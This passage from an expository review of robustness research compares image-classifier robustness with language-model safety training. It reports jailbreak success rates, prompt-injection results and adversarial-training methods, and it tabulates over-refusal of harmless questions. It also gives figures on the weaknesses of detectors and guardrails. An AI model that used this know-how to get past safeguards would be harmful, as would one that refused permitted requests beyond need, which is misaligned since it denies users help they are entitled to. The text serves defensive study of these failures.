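In the ImageNet-R test of OOD generalisation, a larger network helped more than extra labelled data. The larger ResNet cut error on renditions by 5.2 points, about as much as AugMix did, while ten times as much labelled data cut it by 1.1 points. Pre-training on about a billion Instagram pictures could help more, but Hendrycks and colleagues note that Instagram contains artistic renditions, which ImageNet excludes. A broad training set can make a test easier by making its pictures familiar, which is useful to an engineer but doesn't show that the network performs better on unfamiliar pictures.

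The evidence on anomaly detection is mixed. Vaze and colleagues found that more accurate ResNets were better at detecting anomalies, but Krumpl and colleagues did not find this in the transformers they tested in 2026. Li, Lu and colleagues found in 2025 that some new classes were still hard to detect even after internet-scale training.

The 2026 *TriScore* tests of transformers showed that newer designs alone give little protection against a determined attacker. OODRobustBench found that extra data and larger networks do help when combined with adversarial training. A shortage of data limits adversarial training, and this would also explain the 11.6-point gain that Hendrycks and colleagues got from adversarial pre-training.

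### Methods and measures compared

PixMix has the best evidence of improving all three measures in one network, but its resistance to attack is too weak to be useful. In the table, "gain" and "loss" mean relative to comparable training without the method. Except where stated, the detection results don't include attacks on the detector itself.

| Method | OOD generalisation | Attack on the classifier | Anomaly detection | All measured on one network? |
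|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixMix, CIFAR | Gain | Small gain, with a budget of 2 | Gain | Yes |
| PixMix, ImageNet | Gain | No change: 0% accuracy | Gain | Yes |
| AugMix, CIFAR-10 | Gain | Small gain, with a budget of 2 | Loss | Yes |
| Outlier exposure, CIFAR-10 | Small gain on average, but a loss in some noise tests | Small loss | Gain | Yes, apart from the noise tests |
| JEM | Not tested | Gain, on 300 pictures | Gain on faces, loss on house numbers | No: corruptions missing |
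| Pre-training | Little change on renditions | Gain, if both stages are adversarial | Gain | No |
| Rotation prediction | Gain | Gain, with adversarial training | Gain | No |
| Larger networks | Gain on renditions | Gain, with adversarial training | Gain among ResNets, no change for transformers | No |

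## The same three problems in language models

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict text from an enormous collection (pre-training), then to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests (safety training). The image classifier's three problems all have counterparts in safety training.

A jailbreak is a prompt chosen to make the model comply with a request it would normally refuse, so it corresponds to an adversarial example. OOD generalisation here means still refusing harmful requests when they come in an unfamiliar form, such as a language that safety training hardly covered. Anomaly detection means flagging unusual prompts or unusual activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes a prompt.

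### Where the comparison with images breaks down

Text has no agreed perturbation budget. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace every word of a request without changing what it asks for. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) let the attacker submit any text and counted an attack as successful if the model gave an on-topic answer to the original request.

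Researchers can set a numerical limit on changes to embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model turns tokens. An attacker with access to the network can perturb embeddings as PGD perturbs pixels. Most perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any real token, however, so the size of the perturbation is a poor guide to what an attacker can type. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, set the limit to infinity and restricted only the number of attack steps. An attack success rate for a language model therefore always depends on the list of attacks used, and Tramèr's reduction from detectors to classifiers doesn't apply because it needs a distance metric.

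A language model's training distribution is also harder to identify. Anyone can check which classes CIFAR-10 contains, but a language model's training text is vast and its developer often doesn't disclose it. Researchers usually call a prompt out-of-distribution if it comes from a data set that they left out of training. Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared 15 defences in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, but they could tell which prompts were out-of-distribution only for the detectors they had trained themselves.

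### Capabilities that safety training doesn't reach

Wei and colleagues point out that pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A prompt can therefore be familiar from pre-training but out-of-distribution for safety training. The model can understand and answer such a prompt, but its training to refuse doesn't extend to it. They call this mismatched generalisation. An ordinary image classifier has no close equivalent, because it learns both what a cat looks like and when to answer "cat" from the same training set.

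Their other explanation, competing objectives, can apply even when the input is familiar. Training rewards a model for following instructions, continuing text plausibly and refusing harmful requests. A prompt in plain English can make these goals conflict, so that the model is more likely to comply than refuse. More varied safety data could reduce mismatched generalisation, but it wouldn't remove this conflict.

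Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2023. They used 32 harmful requests based on the companies' red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures).

| Share of harmful requests answered | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request as written | 3% | 0% |
| Request in an unusual text encoding | 34% | 38% |
| Best single combination of techniques | 94% | 84% |
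| At least one attack succeeds | 100% | 100% |

They then tried the three best attacks on 317 requests they hadn't seen while designing the attacks. At least one of the three succeeded on 96% of requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. Control experiments support the idea of competing objectives. One attack that relied on instructions to the model succeeded on 25% of requests with GPT-4, and reversing the instructions reduced this to zero. The evidence for mismatched generalisation is less direct, because the companies didn't publish their safety training data and Wei and colleagues had to infer what it lacked from which attacks worked.

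These models are long out of date, but researchers still use the explanation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines it by classifying jailbreaks according to the domains of language that a model's training covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests it by combining techniques that a model resists individually, on the hypothesis that the combination falls outside what safety training covered.

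### Adversarial training and unfamiliar attacks

Adversarial training for language models keeps the min-max form that Mądry and colleagues used for images but changes the loss. Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ a harmful response to it and $y_{\text{refuse}}$ a refusal. With perturbations $\delta$ of the embeddings, the loss is

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta,x+\delta,y)=\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{refuse}}\mid x+\delta).$$

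The attack raises this quantity, which makes the harmful response more likely relative to the refusal, and training lowers it. Another term keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts close to what it was. Other methods train on actual text attacks, which takes much more computation.

*MixAT* (2025) compared these methods on Zephyr-7B, a small open model. The table gives the share of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless questions from XSTest that the model answered. XSTest's harmless questions sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill a stuck computer program.

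| Training | Optimised suffix | Paraphrase | Human-written jailbreaks | Any attack tried | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.0% | 87.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| On suffixes | 0.0% | 65.0% | 45.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| On paraphrases | 55.0% | 2.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| On embeddings | 12.5% | 25.0% | 0.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| MixAT: embeddings around paraphrases | 12.5% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
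| MixAT with suffixes added | 2.5% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Training a language model on one type of attack protects it well against that type but far less against others, much as ℓ∞ training gives image classifiers little protection against attacks that bend shapes. MixAT rewrites a harmful request and then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten version, so it covers a wider region than either method alone. Models trained with MixAT also blocked most attacks they had not been trained on. The test used only 40 harmful requests, so one request changes a success rate by 2.5 percentage points.

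Hu and colleagues later tested the version of MixAT with added suffixes on another small open model, Llama 3 8B. In the original paper, at least one attack succeeded on 15% of requests to this model. Hu and colleagues measured 77%, using 100 different requests and a partly different list of attacks. One new attack accounts for nearly all of these successes, since the success rates of the other four add up to only 10%.

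They explain such failures by separating two sources of error. Adversarial training should minimise the robust risk over the true distribution $q$ of prompts and responses, but in practice it uses a finite data set $D$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\Big[\max_{\delta}L_{\text{adv}}(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]\;\approx\;\frac1{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\max_{\delta}L_{\text{adv}}(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

Most research improves the maximum, the search for a worse perturbation near a known prompt. Hu and colleagues argue that the larger error is in the average, because a few thousand prompts can't represent all the natural ways to phrase a harmful request. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a second language model to generate many more prompts and perturbs the embeddings of each. They prove that if the generated prompts are within an average total variation distance $\varepsilon$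 of the true ones, and the loss is at most $M$ in absolute value, the two risks differ by at most $2M\varepsilon$. Nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ for real prompts, so the theorem is a reason to generate better prompts but not a guarantee for a particular model.

With DAT, at least one attack succeeded on 36% of requests for Llama 3 8B and 18% for the larger Qwen2.5 14B, compared with 77% and 75% for the next-best methods. But DAT generates its training prompts with the same procedure as the new attack that broke the other methods. Against the remaining four attacks on Llama 3 8B, success rates were between 0% and 8% for DAT and between 1% and 4% for MixAT. These results are therefore good evidence that wider coverage helps within the distribution covered, but weaker evidence that it protects against attacks unlike any in training.

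A test shows that DAT needs both the generated prompts and the perturbations to their embeddings. Training on the prompts without the perturbations reduced the new attack's success rate to 23%, but an attack that tries many random alterations still succeeded on 88% of requests. DAT reduced the 88% to zero. This resembles Zou and Liu's bound for images, in which training against attacks and covering more environments reduce different terms.

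Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested transfer under more controlled conditions by turning language models into classifiers, for example of spam, so that every input had a clear right answer. They trained the models against an attack that adds an optimised string to the end of the text. This robustness carried over to a weaker attack at all model sizes. When the attack instead inserted the string nine tenths of the way through the text, larger models kept most of their robustness and smaller ones kept less. When the string was at the beginning, no model was reliably robust.

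### False refusals

Attack success rates don't measure whether a model still answers harmless questions, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The last column of the Zephyr table shows that training on suffixes made Zephyr refuse about two thirds of the harmless questions. MixAT did better on Zephyr, but it reduced the share of harmless questions answered from 98.0% to 40.0% on Llama 3 8B and from 98.8% to 47.2% on Qwen2.5 32B. Some of MixAT's robustness may therefore come from refusing anything that resembles a harmful request.

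DAT also reduced the share of XSTest questions answered, from 66.0% to 46.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 74.8% to 46.4% for Qwen2.5 14B. The two papers give very different figures for the same undefended Llama model, 98.0% and 66.0%, so their scoring must have differed, and only figures from the same paper can be safely compared.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes false refusals as refusal that generalises beyond harmful prompts. Safety training can generalise too much to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and too little to unfamiliar harmful requests. The 2023 version of Claude had both problems. It refused nearly all harmful requests framed as role play, probably because Anthropic had trained it on such cases, but it also refused a harmless request in the same framing and was still vulnerable to other attacks.

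The pattern recurs in *CHASE* (2026), which trains a model against an attacker that discovers its own ways of rewriting requests. It reports broader protection against unfamiliar attacks than training on fixed templates gives. However, the trained model also refuses harmless fiction, role play and games, the framings that jailbreaks use most. According to the paper, these refusals are inseparable from the defence's strength. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026), which perturbs the model's internal activations in deliberately varied ways, reports better resistance to jailbreaks without excessive refusals. Independent attacks will have to confirm this, since MixAT's results also looked much better before others tested it.

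How many false refusals are acceptable depends on the harm at stake, as in Chow's rule for rejection. Refusing a few harmless chemistry questions may be worthwhile if it prevents help with a weapon, but the same refusal rate would be hard to justify for questions about petty vandalism. An attack success rate or refusal rate averaged over all topics is therefore not enough to judge whether a model's false refusals are acceptable.

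### Larger models

Howe and colleagues tested models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters and found that, without safety training, larger models aren't reliably more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, however, one model was easier to attack than another, despite being more than 50 times larger. Size made no difference on a task that compared the lengths of words.

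With adversarial training, however, larger models needed fewer training examples to become robust, though more computation. When the defender doubled the computation spent on adversarial training, the attacker could still restore the old success rate by less than doubling the computation spent on the attack. Attackers therefore had the advantage at every model size tested, although it shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders might eventually gain the advantage, but they are extrapolating from models far smaller than today's leading ones.

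Wei and colleagues argue that scale alone may not help, because each new capability gives safety training more to cover. In 2023, GPT-4 understood encoded harmful requests and answered 34% of them, while the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, mostly because it couldn't understand them. They therefore argue for "safety-capability parity", meaning that the safety mechanism should be as sophisticated as the model it protects.

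### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models generate intermediate text before they answer, and developers can let them generate more of it. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more reasoning helps OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resist attacks without adversarial training. In some tests, the attacker tried to make the model give a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. In others, the model had to answer a question using a web page where the attacker had planted instructions, an attack called prompt injection. In many of these tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as reasoning increased.

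Harmful requests were the main exception. Attackers could phrase them so that it was unclear whether an answer would break the rules, and more reasoning didn't reliably reduce the attackers' success. Even human judges often disagreed about such answers.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found the same division in twelve open models, as they report in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* They raised the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens:

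| Task | Model | Robustness at 100 tokens | Robustness at 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore planted instructions | QwQ-32B | About 35% | About 75% |
| Keep a secret from the prompt | QwQ-32B | About 60% | About 80% |
| Refuse harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | About 70% | About 70% |

In the first two tasks, the prompt specified what the model should protect or ignore. Longer reasoning gave the model more opportunity to apply that rule to an unfamiliar attack. With harmful requests, the model had to rely on what it had learned in safety training about which requests to refuse, and longer reasoning doesn't add information that training left out.

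Longer reasoning also creates a risk if attackers can read it. Suppose each token has at least a probability $p$ of revealing something forbidden, whatever came before it. The chance that this happens somewhere in $L$ tokens is then at least

$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

If $p$ is one in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. When Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning itself for planted instructions, the robustness of one 14-billion-parameter model fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit rose. The final answers didn't necessarily get worse, because a model may mention a planted instruction in its reasoning and then correctly decide to ignore it.

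Reasoning can't recover necessary information that the input has lost. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), Claude used another model's written descriptions to classify adversarially altered pictures. When the describing model had no adversarial training, more reasoning by Claude didn't improve robustness. With descriptions from an adversarially trained model, Claude did better with little reasoning than o1 did with as much reasoning as possible.

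### Detecting harmful content and detecting unusual input

A detector of harmful content should flag a plain request for help with a burglary and accept a harmless recipe in Morse code. A detector of unusual input would tend to do the opposite, because the request is in ordinary English and prompts in Morse code are very unusual.

Perplexity is the simplest measure of unusual text. For a prompt of $n$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, it is

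$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big),$$

where a language model supplies the probabilities. Random-looking strings of tokens have a high perplexity, and fluent sentences have a low one. A filter rejects any prompt above a threshold.

Zizzo and colleagues compared this filter with classifiers trained to recognise malicious prompts. Their familiar test sets contained 9,543 harmless and 1,844 malicious prompts, and their unfamiliar test sets contained 10,327 harmless and 376 malicious prompts. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from these counts and either the published precision and recall or the published accuracy.

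| Detector | Malicious prompts caught, familiar sets | Malicious prompts caught, unfamiliar sets | False alarms, familiar sets | False alarms, unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 9.1% | 0.3% | 10% | 15% |
| OpenAI moderation service | 17.1% | 7.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Random forest on single words | 61.8% | 39.6% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 96.3% | 91.0% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
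| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 91.6% | 94.4% | 1.9% | 5.2% |

The perplexity filter was more likely to reject a harmless prompt than a malicious one, because most of the malicious prompts were fluent. It was designed for attacks that add strings of nonsense, and Howe and colleagues found that a newer attack of this type can bypass it too. The moderation service checks for categories of harmful content, but some of the malicious prompts were attempts to extract hidden instructions, and these attempts can be worded harmlessly.

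DeBERTa, a small language model that Zizzo and colleagues trained as a classifier, still caught most unfamiliar attacks, but its false-alarm rate rose sevenfold. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, a detector with DeBERTa's rates on the unfamiliar collection would raise about 2,900 false alarms for every 91 attacks it caught. IBM's Granite Guardian did well on both collections, but Zizzo and colleagues didn't control its training, so the division into familiar and unfamiliar doesn't apply to it.

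Public test prompts can make detectors look better than they are. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested detectors on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but was 57.2 percentage points less accurate on the new prompts than on the public ones. The public prompts were openly harmful, while the harmful purpose of the new ones was hidden in context. Accuracy may have dropped because the detector had memorised public prompts, because the new ones were harder, or for both reasons.

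The choice of threshold matters as much as it did for images. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) tested a small classifier on three families of attack absent from its training. At the default threshold it caught all 160 prompts from two families and none of the 60 from the third. At a much lower threshold it caught every prompt. Lowering a threshold can only increase false alarms, and an operator wouldn't know in advance that an unfamiliar attack required a lower one. Detectors that reason before they decide may generalise better. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that, among detectors trained on the same data, its own did best in five of six comparisons on unfamiliar data sets.

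Other detectors use the model's activations, as the Mahalanobis detector does for images. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports consistent signs of jailbreaks in the activations of several model families. But the choice of harmless prompts affects such results. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) measures how uncertain a model's predictions are at its intermediate layers, and finds it harder to separate jailbreaks from the harmless prompts in JailbreakBench, a public test collection. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) notes that detectors, like safety-trained models, can react to alarming words in harmless requests, so it tests detectors on such requests and against attackers with full access to both the model and the detector. A detector that hasn't been tested both ways may have learned only what published attacks look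 like.

The best evidence from deployed systems comes from detectors of harmful content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate classifiers that screen conversations with Claude. They blocked a varied set of jailbreaks, including unfamiliar strategies, and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations. Running them took 23.7% more computation. The increase in refusals isn't comparable with the much larger losses on XSTest, because real conversations contain few questions that sound dangerous.

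A later version, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), first checks every exchange with a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations. A second stage combines a probe with an external classifier. Of the four systems compared, this one needed the least computation and had the fewest serious vulnerabilities found per thousand red-teaming queries. That rate depends on the human attackers' skill and persistence, and the four systems faced separate red-teaming campaigns with different numbers of queries.
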